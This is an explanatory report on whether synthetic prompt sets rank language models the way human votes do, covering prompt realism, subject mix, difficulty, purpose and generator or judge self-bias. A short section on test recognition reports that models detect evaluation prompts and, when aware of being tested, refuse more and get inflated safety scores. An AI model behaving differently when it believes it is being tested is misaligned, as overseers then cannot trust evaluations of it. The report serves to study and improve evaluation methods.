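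## Do the prompts need to resemble what real users write?

A synthetic prompt set can look artificial and still rank models much as people do. Its rankings are more likely to differ from people's when it covers the wrong subjects, because people's favorite models for one kind of request may be mediocre at another. Some of the clearest evidence for this comes from human votes alone, so an automated judge's mistakes can't explain it.

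### Four kinds of realism

Prompts can resemble those of real users in wording, subject mix, difficulty and purpose, and a set can be realistic in one of these but not another. For example, a polished paragraph about a common coding error has a realistic subject but unrealistic wording.

| Kind of realism | Example of a mismatch | How it could reorder models |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | The prompts are full, formal sentences, but users type hurried fragments | One model is better at working out what a vague message means |
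| Subject mix | Half the prompts ask for essays, but users mostly ask about code | One model writes better and the other codes better |
| Difficulty | The prompts are competition problems, but users need everyday arithmetic | One model is better at hard problems but makes simple answers too long |
| Purpose | Nobody needs the answers, but users will act on them | One model is more often correct and the other more pleasant to read |

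A mismatch changes the ranking only if it affects some models more than others. Suppose that model m has an average score of sₘ on real-user prompts and sₘ + c + dₘ on synthetic ones. Here c is the effect that all the models share, and dₘ is whatever remains for model m. If A leads B on real-user prompts, A's lead on the synthetic prompts is

$$(s_A+c+d_A)-(s_B+c+d_B)=(s_A-s_B)+(d_A-d_B)$$

The shared effect c cancels out, so if formal wording lowers every model's score by half a point, the ranking stays the same. B overtakes A only if the synthetic prompts raise B's score relative to A's by more than A's original lead. A small difference in effects can therefore swap two models only if their scores were already close.

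### Wording

People find generated prompts about as realistic as real ones, at least on political subjects. In *Templated or fully synthetic?*, Chalkidis (2026) gave three people 120 sets of three prompts. Each set contained a real-user, a generated and a template prompt on the same topic. The raters ranked the prompts by how likely a real person was to type them into a chatbot, and could give ties. The mean rank was 1.25 for real prompts, 1.26 for generated prompts and 1.53 for template prompts, with 1 as the most realistic.

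The raters agreed only weakly, at 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. The generator, Claude Opus 4.8, also had the advantage of seeing 20 real prompts as examples. A generator that works only from a list of topics and styles, like the one in *Zero-shot Benchmarking*, might write less convincing prompts.

Chalkidis then tested whether the way the prompts were made affected the political stance of the answers. GPT 5.4 mini and Grok 4.3 answered the template and generated prompts, and three other models rated each answer from −2 (fully on one side of the issue) to +2 (fully on the other). For prompts meant to be neutral, GPT 5.4 mini's answers were on average 0.48 from neutral with templates and 0.07 with generated prompts. When the prompts asked for information about climate change, the average was −1.63 with templates, which is strongly in favour of urgent action, and −0.39 with generated prompts.

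Most of the difference came from the phrases in the templates' slots. One supposedly neutral phrase was "the climate change and the appropriate policy response", which the model seems to have treated as a statement that the problem is severe. Another referred to "the Russian invasion and action in Ukraine". These two topics accounted for 85% of the difference on neutral prompts. A phrase has to fit grammatically into every template, and it can easily imply an opinion the researcher didn't intend.

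These results describe the political stance of the answers. Nobody voted on which answers they preferred, and two models are too few for a useful ranking. If a slanted phrase changes every model's answers in the same way, people may still prefer the same models. The more general risk for a benchmark is that a phrase in a template can mean something other than what its author intended, and the mistake is then repeated in every prompt that uses the phrase.

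Wording can also change how models rank when the prompts have no political content. For *MÖVE*, a benchmark for the German public sector, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) had 15 models summarise 850 EU legal documents. They tried three prompts: a generic instruction, their usual prompt with a role and some context, and a detailed prompt that asks for four specific sections.

Average scores rose slightly as the prompts became more specific, from 0.673 to 0.681 and then 0.694. Individual models also changed rank, by up to seven places on the combined score and up to ten on one of its three components, how closely a summary matches a reference text. Kendall's tau between the rankings from any two prompts was 0.58 to 0.77, so 12 to 22 of the 105 pairs of models changed order.

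The ranking changed mostly in the middle, where a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 in the score could move a model several places. The best and worst groups stayed the same. Some of the swaps may be due to chance, since models with such close scores might also trade places in a second run with the same prompt. The detailed prompt also changes the task a little by requiring a particular structure. Because no people ranked the summaries, the experiment can't show which wording produces a ranking closest to human preferences.

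Tests with fixed answers give similar results. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) finds that paraphrased questions expose weaknesses in the models but largely preserve their ranking. *The Wording Effect* (2026) describes a program that rewords a problem without changing the answer, by altering the phrasing, the names of people and things, the tone and context, or the order of the sentences. After a change in sentence structure, the model Phi-4 replied that there was not enough information to solve a problem whose answer was 188 mm. Rewording can also turn wrong answers into right ones.

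*The Wording Effect* also cites evidence that optimising a benchmark's prompts can change which model comes first. A developer who finds one model narrowly ahead of another could therefore reword the prompts and grade the new answers. If the lead disappears, it was too small to rely on.

### When models recognise a test

Artificial wording could also affect the results if models detect it and respond differently. Three language models did the same ranking task as Chalkidis's human raters and singled out template prompts much more clearly. Template prompts took first place less often than the most highly ranked kind of prompt, by 14.5 percentage points among the people and 29.5 points among the models. Chalkidis did not test whether recognising an artificial prompt changes a model's answer.

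*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) describes several cues that reveal a test, including multiple choice and other rigid formats, invented names and websites, questions from well-known benchmarks, and clues that let a model work out why someone would ask. Templates are especially prone to the first two because they repeat the same structure and often need made-up details.

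Models can distinguish tests from ordinary use even when they don't mention it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity. Given one prompt from a test and one from ordinary use, the classifier correctly identified the test prompt more than 70% of the time for all six models in the study, compared with 50% for guessing.

Recognising a test also appears to affect how models behave, though most of the evidence concerns safety. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) summarises studies in which models that remarked on being tested also refused more requests and got inflated safety scores. This may partly be because suspicious requests prompt both refusals and remarks about tests. The paper also cites stronger evidence from experiments in which researchers altered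 a model's internal representation of being tested, which changed how often it complied with harmful requests.

These studies measured safety, not which answers people prefer. The effect on a ranking by preference may well be smaller, because few prompts in a general benchmark give a model a reason to refuse, and if all models become equally cautious, their order stays the same. A model could still gain places if it recognised tests more often than other models and wrote better answers when it did.

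*Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (2025) describes a way to make test prompts look less like tests. Earlier research had found that they tend to be longer and more structured than ordinary prompts. Claude Sonnet 3.5 writes seven versions of each prompt that sound more natural, and a classifier selects the one that looks most like ordinary use. A developer could do the same with generated prompts. The selected versions may still differ from real prompts, so it would be sensible to compare a few of them with what users actually type.

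### Subject mix

Suppose that model A beats model B on 60% of prompts about code and on 45% of all others. If a share p of the prompts is about code, A's overall win rate is

$$0.60\,p+0.45\,(1-p)$$

Model A ranks ahead of model B only when code makes up more than a third of the prompts. Even if every verdict is correct, B is narrowly ahead with 30% code, and A is ahead with 40%.

Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, measured how much the subject matters on Arena. They analysed 135,634 votes on 53 models from April to July 2025, sorted the prompts into 53 categories, and ranked the models in each. About 30% of the prompts concerned programming and AI development. These are the correlations between some of the category rankings and the overall ranking:

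| Category | Spearman's rho with the overall ranking |
|---|---|
| Applied engineering, home maintenance, servers and storage | above 0.93 |
| Simple questions and quick facts | 0.76 |
| Building the visible part of websites | 0.70 |
| Data processing and analysis | 0.60 |

None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. In mathematics, minimax-m1 rose from 19th place to first, with 138 wins and 30 losses. A benchmark with only data-processing prompts could therefore have a rho of 0.60 with Arena's overall ranking even if Arena's visitors graded every answer.

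Some of these differences are due to chance. In an average category, each model gets only about 70 votes with a winner, so its win rate has a margin of error of about 12 points. The category with the lowest correlation out of 53 is also likely to look more unusual than it is. Chance is much less likely to explain why minimax-m1 did far better in mathematics than elsewhere.

Jung and colleagues also built a web tool that lets people choose the categories they care about, weight them, and see how the ranking changes. A developer can weight a synthetic prompt set in the same way. If 10% of the generated prompts concern refunds but 40% of customers' questions do, each refund prompt should count more. But weights can't make up for a missing subject, such as software development in the English set of *Zero-shot Benchmarking*.

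### A separate ranking for every prompt

Narrow subjects get few votes. Only 0.6% of Arena's prompts are about SQL, a language for querying databases. In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) estimate that a stable SQL ranking would need 3,000 to 5,000 votes on such prompts, which would require Arena to collect around a million votes in total. They instead trained a language model to predict a different ranking for each prompt.

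Frick and colleagues took an existing language model, replaced the layer that produces text with one that outputs a strength score for each of 130 chatbots, and trained the system on up to 1.5 million Arena votes. Its only input is the prompt, z, without the chatbots' answers. It predicts the vote between two chatbots with the Bradley-Terry formula, using θₘ(z), the strength of chatbot m on that prompt, instead of a single overall score for each chatbot.

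They then tested it on 41,507 votes held out of the training data. Arena's average ranking predicted these votes somewhat better than a coin toss, and the new system's improvement over that ranking was several times as large. The system predicts that o1-mini is much better than GPT-4o at arithmetic and much worse at suspenseful horror stories.

Frick and colleagues also tested the system on Arena itself. Each prompt went to the chatbot with the highest predicted strength, and visitors voted on the answer as usual. The best of four versions scored 1389, 25 points more than the strongest chatbot it could choose from. These votes were new, so the gain reflects real differences between prompts. The system also did better than any chatbot in its pool on LiveBench, a test with fixed answers, which suggests that its predictions are useful beyond Arena's prompts.

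To rank models for a whole set of prompts, the system averages its predictions. For prompts drawn from a set Q, A's expected win rate against B is

$$P_Q(A \text{ beats } B)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}\left[\frac{1}{1+e^{\,\theta_B(z)-\theta_A(z)}}\right]$$

A program then finds the set of Bradley-Terry scores that best fits these averages. In tests on Chinese and mathematical prompts, 100 to 250 prompts were enough to come close to the best result that could be expected.

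A developer could use this method to check the subject mix of a synthetic set before collecting any answers. The system would predict one ranking from the generated prompts and another from a sample of real-user prompts. If the two differed, the prompts would have to be the cause, since no judge is involved. Frick and colleagues did not try this with generated prompts, and unfamiliar wording might make the predictions less accurate. The method also can't rank a new model that has no votes.

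### Difficulty

Less typical prompts can give a better ranking if they are also harder. Arena-Hard's filter, which keeps only prompts with at least six of seven qualities, is a good example. The seven qualities are:

1. Specificity: does it ask for a clearly defined result?
2. Domain knowledge: does it test knowledge of a particular field?
3. Complexity: does it have several parts or levels?
4. Problem-solving: does the model have to analyse a problem and work out a solution?
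5. Creativity: does it need a creative approach?
6. Technical accuracy: does the answer have to be precise and correct?
7. Real-world application: is it related to practical use?

Arena-Hard's prompts are real but far from typical. When GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 75,000 Arena prompts for these seven qualities, only 17.9% had six or more. "Yo, what up my brother" has none, and a question about who was president of the United States in 1975 has four. A physics problem about an accelerating aeroplane has six, and a request for a program that counts the faces in each frame of a video has all seven.

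Li and colleagues compared the filtered prompts with random ones from the same sources, using GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. They did this for Arena and for WildChat, a collection of conversations between users and ChatGPT:

| Prompts | Number | Spearman's rho with Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, filtered (Arena-Hard) | 500 | 94.7% |
| Arena, first random sample | 500 | 64.7% |
| Arena, second random sample | 500 | 72.5% |
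| WildChat, filtered | 250 | 91.5% |
| WildChat, random sample | 250 | 45.5% |

The random samples were closer to what people really ask, but they matched the human ranking much less well. One reason is that easy prompts provide little information. Suppose that A and B do equally well on a share e of the prompts, and that A wins a share q of the comparisons on the rest. A's overall win rate differs from one half by

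$$(1-e)\left(q-\tfrac12\right)$$

Easy prompts can't reverse A's lead, but they shrink it and make it harder to detect. If a fraction e of the prompts are easy, the number of prompts needed grows in proportion to 1/(1 − e)², so a test where half the prompts are easy needs four times as many. Arena has millions of votes, enough to make up for easy prompts, but a benchmark with 500 prompts is too small to do that.

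A lack of information probably doesn't explain everything. The two random samples from Arena still separated about 75% of model pairs with confidence, compared with 80.5% for Arena-Hard, so the judge's scores seem to have confidently separated some pairs that people ranked the other way. When both answers are good enough, the judge's choice may depend on length or formatting, where its preferences may differ from those of human voters.

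The filter also changed the mix of subjects. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their seven qualities may favour technical prompts, so difficulty may not explain all of the improvement. Harder prompts also aren't always better, because a prompt doesn't help rank models if they all fail it or all answer it well. Many prompts that were hard in 2024 are probably easy for the best models now.

The best model can also depend on how difficult the prompts are. In Jung and colleagues' data, the ranking for simple questions correlated only at rho = 0.76 with the overall ranking. A company whose customers mostly ask simple questions could therefore choose the wrong model if it tested only on hard ones. It would do better to test on a larger number of simple prompts.

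Pombal and Martins's team found that real-user prompts usually matched Arena's rankings better than generated prompts did under the same judge, but their real prompts came from Arena-Hard. Given these results, a random sample of real prompts might have matched Arena less closely than the generated set did.

### Purpose

A prompt's purpose is the hardest part of realism to copy, because it depends on the person as well as the text. Even Arena's visitors don't always want an answer. Jung and colleagues found more than 1,000 prompts that were only a greeting, such as "hi there", and 205 versions of a question about the number of r's in "strawberry". Visitors picked a winner in 79% of the comparisons that began with a greeting, although the answers were often nearly identical.

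A visitor's purpose can also affect the vote. Jung and colleagues examined 2,143 comparisons of answers to mathematics questions where two judge models agreed on which answers were correct. When only one answer was correct, visitors chose it 74% of the time. When both were correct, visitors still picked a winner 56% of the time, and the style of explanation seems to have influenced their choice.

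Many of the mistakes involved calculations such as discounts, taxes and square roots. A person about to pay the tax has more reason to check the result than someone trying out chatbots. A benchmark could match Arena perfectly and still rank a more readable but less accurate model too high for a company whose customers will act on the answers. More realistic wording would not help, because a person who needs the answer and a person trying out chatbots can write the same prompt.

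Generated prompts also tend to have a clearer purpose than real ones. Chalkidis asked two people to label each prompt as a request for information, an opinion or help with writing. Their labels matched the intended ones with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 for generated prompts and 0.49 for real ones. Some models are better than others at guessing what an unclear user wants or asking a useful question, and this difference is harder to see when every request is clear.

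Some generated prompts were vague in a different way. For example, some referred to "the war" without identifying it. A real user would have had a particular war in mind and could have judged whether the model guessed correctly, but a generated prompt has no user who knows which war was meant.

### An early comparison with real users' instructions

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether a public set of instructions could stand in for those of real users. They combined 805 instructions from five existing collections to resemble what people had typed into a demonstration of a chatbot called Alpaca. They could not publish the users' own instructions for privacy reasons, but they selected 200 of them for a comparison, leaving out any that contained personal information, were unsafe or asked about the chatbot itself.

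Simulated judges built from language models compared the answers of 11 systems with those of OpenAI's Davinci003 on both sets. The systems' win rates on the two sets were almost perfectly correlated, with an r² of 0.97. But the systems ranged widely, from LLaMA 7B, which won about 11% of the time on the public set, to GPT-4, which won 79%. With a range that wide, r² can be very high even if some systems with similar win rates rank in a different order on the two sets.

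The comparison is also weak evidence about generated prompts. The 80 Vicuna questions, which GPT-4 wrote, made up only a tenth of the public set. The same simulated judges graded both sets, so the result shows that the two sets of instructions were similar, not that people would have ranked the systems the same way. Dubois and colleagues noted that the instructions in both sets were fairly simple and had no follow-up questions.

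### Template prompts and human votes

Few researchers have compared template prompts directly with human preferences. The closest test involves IFEval, a set of 541 prompts that add constraints, such as a minimum word count or a required keyword, to ordinary requests. The constraints come from a fixed list, as in a template, but the requests vary more. A program, rather than a judge, checks whether each answer meets the constraints.

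Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, compared several benchmarks with Arena's style-controlled ranking of 23 models from April 2025:

| Benchmark | Spearman's rho with Arena |
|---|---|
| IFEval, with lenient checking | 0.919 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.905 |
| MixEval | 0.816 |
| AlpacaEval | 0.761 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 0.746 |

IFEval did best, even though few people write prompts like these for their own purposes and the program checks only the constraints. MixEval, whose questions were chosen for their similarity to real users' queries, did less well. But MixEval mostly uses multiple-choice and short-answer questions, and that format, rather than what the prompts ask about, may be the reason.

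IFEval's lead over Arena-Hard is too small to mean much. With 23 models, the 95% confidence interval for a rho of 0.92 runs from roughly 0.82 to 0.97. IFEval's correlation also comes mostly from separating strong models from weak ones. In the scores Liu and colleagues list, it correctly orders 131 of the 132 pairs between Arena's top 11 models and the other 12. Within the top 11, leaving out ties, it correctly orders only 34 of 53 pairs (64%), while Arena-Hard does somewhat better, with 39 of 54 (72%).

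The two benchmarks' rankings also seem to contain different errors. When Liu and colleagues averaged each model's positions on IFEval and Arena-Hard, rho rose to 0.946. Artificial prompts with automatic checks can thus be an inexpensive addition to a test that uses a judge, even when they are a poor way to choose between the best models.

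## Does a generated prompt set favour the model that wrote it?

A generated prompt set can favour the model that wrote it, but the advantage is usually small when the model writes only the prompts, at least in languages it knows well. The advantage tends to be larger when the model also supplies the answer key or grades the answers. These forms of self-bias distort a ranking when it includes the generator or a closely related model.

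### Separating prompt writing from grading

In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) measured both sources of self-bias in machine translation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts per language, following the instructions from *Zero-shot Benchmarking*, and each model translated all the texts. For every text, the team ranked the three translations by score, with 1 as the best, and averaged each model's ranks.

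Write θ with the subscripts i and o for model i's average rank on the benchmark that model o made, and |M| for the number of models. The self-bias of model i is its rank on its own benchmark minus its average rank on its peers' benchmarks:

$$\text{bias}_i=\theta_{i,i}-\frac{1}{|M|-1}\sum_{o\neq i}\theta_{i,o}$$

A negative value means that the model ranks better on its own benchmark. These are the average ranks when each model both wrote the texts and graded the translations, for translation from Aymara, Bemba, Kurdish and Luo into English:

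| Translator | Gemini's benchmark | GPT-4.1's benchmark | Claude's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.222 | 1.509 | 1.457 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.525 | 1.222 | 1.506 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.564 | 1.782 | 1.123 |

Claude's self-bias is 1.123 − (1.564 + 1.782)/2, or −0.550. Claude came first on its own benchmark and last on the other two. A different model ranked as the best translator on each of the three benchmarks.

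Xu and Agrawal's team also tested the two roles separately. To test writing, they had the models write the texts and scored the translations with MetricX-QE, an automatic metric unrelated to any of the models. To test grading, they had the models grade translations of human-written texts from the FLORES-200 collection.

| Role | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the texts | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
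| Grading the translations | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
| Both | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

The team concludes that the biases from writing and grading compound, because every model showed a larger bias when it did both than when it only wrote. But Gemini and GPT-4.1 showed a larger bias when they only graded than when they did both. The team warns that the grading figures come from different texts and are not directly comparable. A cleaner test would keep the generated texts and change only the judge, from the generator to one of its peers.

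The formula also has two weaknesses. One is that it treats a benchmark with many ties as favourable. Without ties, the three ranks would add up to 6, but on these benchmarks they total between 4.1 and 4.5, so tied translations must have shared the better rank. Claude's benchmark has the lowest total, so it had the most ties and gave every model a better rank. Subtracting each benchmark's average rank first changes the three self-biases to −0.26, −0.40 and −0.44. All three models still favour themselves, but Claude no longer stands out.

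The other weakness is that the peers' self-bias affects the result. Suppose three models are equally good and Claude's benchmark is fair, so each has an average rank of 2 on it. If Gemini and GPT-4.1 each put themselves first on their own benchmarks, Claude's average rank there is 2.5. Its measured self-bias is then 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, even though its benchmark is fair. With only three models, and peer rankings in place of human ones, the figures are good evidence of self-bias in this group but a poor guide to which model is most biased.

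### Why a generator might do better on its own texts

One possible reason for self-bias is that the generator writes texts that suit its own skills. In the main experiment, each model wrote a reference translation along with each text, so it may have avoided sentences it could not translate. When Gemini wrote Bemba texts without references, MetricX-QE's error score for the translations rose from 2.73 to 8.49. But other models may also have found the texts written with references easier, and leaving out the references did not remove the self-bias. For Bemba, the self-bias went from −0.59 to −0.52 for Gemini, from −0.20 to −0.25 for GPT-4.1 and from −0.62 to −0.76 for Claude.

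Another reason could be that models write narrow, repetitive text in languages they know poorly. The team measured how many character sequences each text shared with the five texts most similar to it. Although GPT-4.1's Bemba texts each had a different topic, they scored 37.8 against one another and only about 32 against Gemini's or Claude's.

One of Gemini's Aymara texts about mobile phones gets stuck in a loop, repeating a single word dozens of times. Such loops appeared in 22.3% of Gemini's texts, 5.8% of GPT-4.1's and none of Claude's. Gemini's translation of the phone text leaves out the repetition, and the team suggests that models are better at repairing their own faulty texts.

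The evidence for this is thin. Gemini repaired 12 of its own 89 looping texts, while GPT-4.1 repaired eight of them and Claude five. Of GPT-4.1's 23 looping texts, Claude repaired five, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini repaired four each. These counts are converted from percentages. Claude wrote no looping texts, so loops can't explain its self-bias.

Judges may also recognise and prefer their own style. Xu and Agrawal's team based this explanation on earlier research and did not test it directly. In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) found that models often claim to have written whichever text they think is better, and that their ability to recognise their own text varies with the test format, which makes the explanation hard to test.

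When the models wrote in English and translated into Bemba or Aymara, self-bias was much smaller, at no more than 0.15 in either direction. The team attributes this to all three models writing varied English, which gives their texts fewer distinctive patterns. But bias from grading alone was also much smaller for translations out of English, and people wrote those source texts, so repetitive generated text can't explain that part of the difference. Perhaps the judges recognise their own style more easily when the translations they grade are in English.

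### Choosing more varied texts

If repetitive texts cause some of the bias, removing them should reduce it. The team selected three sets of 50 from each model's 200 texts: those most similar to the model's other texts, those least similar, and a random sample. The table gives the self-bias for each set, averaged over translation from Aymara and Bemba into English.

| Role and selection | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
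|---|---|---|---|
| Writing only, most similar | −0.240 | −0.296 | −0.205 |
| Writing only, random | −0.207 | −0.240 | −0.053 |
| Writing only, most varied | −0.170 | −0.195 | 0.045 |
| Both roles, most similar | −0.400 | −0.280 | −0.685 |
| Both roles, random | −0.342 | −0.256 | −0.616 |
| Both roles, most varied | −0.250 | −0.265 | −0.600 |

With writing alone, the most varied texts gave a significantly smaller bias than the most similar ones for all three models. The paper calls the improvement more modest for Claude, but its table shows the largest change for Claude.

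A developer would normally start with an unfiltered set, so the more useful comparison is between the random and the most varied texts. By this comparison, filtering reduces the bias from writing by 0.04 to 0.10. When the generator also grades, filtering helps Gemini but makes almost no difference to the other two. Filtering also requires four times as many texts as the final set contains. The instructions already varied the topic, style and length of the texts, but this was not enough to prevent self-bias.

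### Chat prompts in English, Korean and Bemba

The team also had the three models write Arena-style prompts and grade the answers. The team describes self-bias as near zero in English and Korean and much stronger in Bemba and Aymara. But its table shows a self-bias of about −0.2 for GPT-4.1 in English and Korean, almost the same as in Bemba.

Most of that figure is probably not favouritism, because Gemini and Claude also ranked better on GPT-4.1's English benchmark than they did elsewhere, by 0.122 and 0.107. Ties are the likely reason, as in the translation test. The second table below corrects for this by subtracting each benchmark's average effect on all three models.

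| Self-bias as published | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −0.018 | −0.205 | 0.005 |
| Korean | 0.068 | −0.208 | −0.038 |
| Bemba | −0.385 | −0.218 | −0.180 |

| Self-bias after the correction | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −0.06 | −0.06 | −0.10 |
| Korean | −0.03 | −0.10 | −0.06 |
| Bemba | −0.39 | −0.09 | −0.31 |

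After the correction, self-bias is small for every model in English and Korean, though always in the model's own favour. In Bemba it is large for Gemini and Claude. The team's conclusion therefore seems roughly right, even though the published figures for GPT-4.1 don't support it.

Self-bias can also look small because a test is too easy. For translation from Chinese into English, Gemini gave each of the three models an average score of at least 5.998 out of 6. Scores that high leave almost no room for favouritism to show, and harder prompts in the same language might reveal more of it.

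### When the generator also writes the answer key

If a prompt has a correct answer, the generator usually supplies that too. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, tested seven models on questions they had written themselves and on two human-written benchmarks, MATH for mathematics and MMLU-Pro for language understanding. Some sets are harder than others, so the researchers divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of reference models on the same set. With a for a model's accuracy and ā for this average, the self-bias of model m is

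$$B(m)=\frac{a_m(\text{own set})}{\bar a(\text{own set})}-\frac{a_m(\text{human set})}{\bar a(\text{human set})}$$

A positive self-bias means the model gains from its own questions. The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the reference models average 60%, a self-bias of 0.103 corresponds to about 6 percentage points.

The researchers then tested three possible causes separately. To test wording, they had each model rephrase the human-written questions. To test the answer key, they had each model answer those questions and used its answers as the key. To test the choice of questions, they had OpenAI's o3-mini stand in for human annotators by rephrasing and answering the questions each model had written.

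| Cause | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| The model's wording | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| The model's choice of questions | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| The model's answer key | 0.092 | 0.055 |

The answer key matters most because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. If model A always answers 12 to a question whose correct answer is 15, its key will mark its own answer right and everyone else's 15 wrong. Yuan and colleagues also prove that this helps models on average. Write pᵢ(y) for the chance that model i gives the answer y, and T for the number of models. Compared with a key from a randomly chosen model, a key of their own raises the models' average expected accuracy by

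$$\frac{1}{2T^2}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}\sum_y\left[p_i(y)-p_j(y)\right]^2$$

This can't be negative, and it is zero only if all the models give each answer with the same probability.

Open-ended chat prompts often have no answer key, which removes the largest of the three causes. But the problem can return if the generator also acts as the judge, because it may accept a mistake it would have made itself.

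A statistical test suggested that several of the seven models had seen the human-written benchmarks, which served as the reference, in training. That would raise those models' scores on the benchmarks and make their self-bias look smaller than it was.

### Using several generators

Yuan and colleagues designed a correction that uses several generators:

1. The generators pool their lists of topics and other attributes, and each writes questions from the combined list.
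2. They rephrase one another's questions, so that no set has a single style.
3. Each generator sees how the others answered its questions and may revise its answer key.
4. A program combines the sets. It gives more weight to a set if its results correlate closely with those of the combined set, and it recalculates the weights until they settle.

Across three tasks and two ways of generating questions, this reduced average self-bias from 0.113 to about 0.01. The average correlation with human-written benchmarks rose from 0.655 to 0.833, and token use rose by about 30%. These benchmarks were again tests with fixed answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether the rankings came closer to people's votes.

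Most of the improvement came from mixing the sets in equal parts. In mathematics, the first three steps lowered self-bias from 0.121 to 0.100, mixing lowered it to 0.022, and the weights then lowered it to 0.014.

Mixing questions from several models reduces each model's advantage largely by diluting it. If a model has an advantage of b on its own questions and wrote one of T equal parts of the set, its advantage on the whole set is about b/T. An advantage of 0.100 would fall to 0.033 with three generators and 0.014 with seven. The measured advantages for equal parts were 0.031 and 0.008.

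A mixed set can still slightly disadvantage other models, since a model that wrote none of the questions gets none of these gains. Using a generator that isn't being ranked avoids this. When Xu and Agrawal's team used its three models to rank three open models on Bemba, Gemma 3 27B came first, Mistral Large second and Qwen3 32B third every time. However, the gaps between the open models were large, so this was an easy test.

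### The generator's advantage in newer tests

Tests published in 2026 mostly find that models gain little on average from writing the prompts, but some find large advantages for particular models. *Agents-as-Peers* (Margalit, Avram and colleagues, 2026) uses the prompts most like those in chat. Twelve models each wrote 35 questions, including creative and practical ones, and all twelve answered all 420 and graded the answers from 1 to 10. Excluding the grades models gave their own answers, the models scored only 0.039 points higher on their own questions than on the others.

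Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.41 points higher on its own questions and Grok 4.1 Fast 0.47 points lower. These figures partly reflect how hard each model's questions are, because all models, including the one that wrote them, score lower on hard questions. The average over all 12 models is more reliable because these differences in difficulty cancel out.

*DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks that require software tools. Models from several families (related models from one developer) wrote the tasks, and a program checked the results, so no judge could favour any model. On average, models scored 0.5 percentage points higher on tasks from their own family. But GLM-5.1 solved 71.9% of its own family's tasks and 46.4% of the rest, while MiniMax-M3 scored 19 points lower on its own family's tasks than on the rest.

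GLM-5.1's advantage on tasks written by its own family had a limited effect on the ranking because those tasks made up only about 15% of the set, judging by its scores. Its 25.5-point advantage on them raised its overall score by only about 4 points. When the researchers left each model's own-family tasks out of its score, GLM-5.1 fell from second place to third. The new ranking of all 24 models correlated almost perfectly with the old one (rho = 0.997).

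The clearest sign of self-bias comes from an experiment that replaced the generator. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ranked 21 models on how well they judged pairs of conversations. The generator had planted a flaw in one conversation of each pair, and the judges had to identify which one, where the flaw was and what kind it was. With GPT-5.5 as the generator, GPT-5.5 ranked second and Claude Opus 4.7 eleventh. When Opus 4.7 replaced it as the generator, Opus rose to third and GPT-5.5 fell to seventh.

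The other 19 models stayed in almost the same order, with a rho of 0.98. The second set had only 107 usable pairs of conversations, so chance may explain some of the movement, but it probably doesn't explain why both generators gained so much from their own conversations. The generator also determined the correct answers here, so the result applies more to tests with an answer key than to chat prompts.

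Smaller checks found no general advantage. In *RoleConflictBench* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best score whether GPT-4.1 or Gemini had written the test. In *SemVerBench* (2026), which tests knowledge of software version rules, no model did significantly better on its own family's questions, and Gemini did significantly worse. In *UniCode* (2025), six models' scores on programming problems from one generator had a correlation of 0.984 with their scores on problems from another.

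Some checks can't easily distinguish self-bias from ability. *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) compares the average accuracy of the generator's family with that of all other models and finds a difference near zero for four families. But a strong family would look biased by this measure even on a fair test, and a weak family's low scores could hide a real advantage. *MultivationBench* (2026) avoids this problem by testing whether the generator's family does especially well on the generated tasks. The family did better overall but had no reliable extra gain on those tasks, so its lead probably reflects ability.

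### Judges that favour their relatives

Excluding the judge from the contest may not be enough if other models from its family take part. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four model families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compare those families' answers to 194 prompts. No model judged its own answers. For each family, the researchers compared the support its answers received from its own family's judge with the average from the other three judges.

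The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% of the available support, and the other judges gave them 54.4%, a difference of 7.6 points. For Yi, the figures were 49.7% and 42.1%, also a difference of 7.6 points. Because Qwen's answers were the best of the four and Yi's the worst, comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others would have misleadingly shown a strong bias for Qwen and none for Yi.

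All four judges favoured their own family, by between 3.4 and 8.4 points. The average of 6.7 points is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in a top ten from AlpacaEval. Answers from their own family were also more predictable to the judges, which gave each token about twice the probability on average. Accounting for this in a statistical model shrank the estimated family effect by 61%, which supports, but doesn't prove, the idea that judges prefer familiar text. The judges were older open models that reversed 55% of their verdicts when the order of the answers was swapped, so stronger judges may behave differently.

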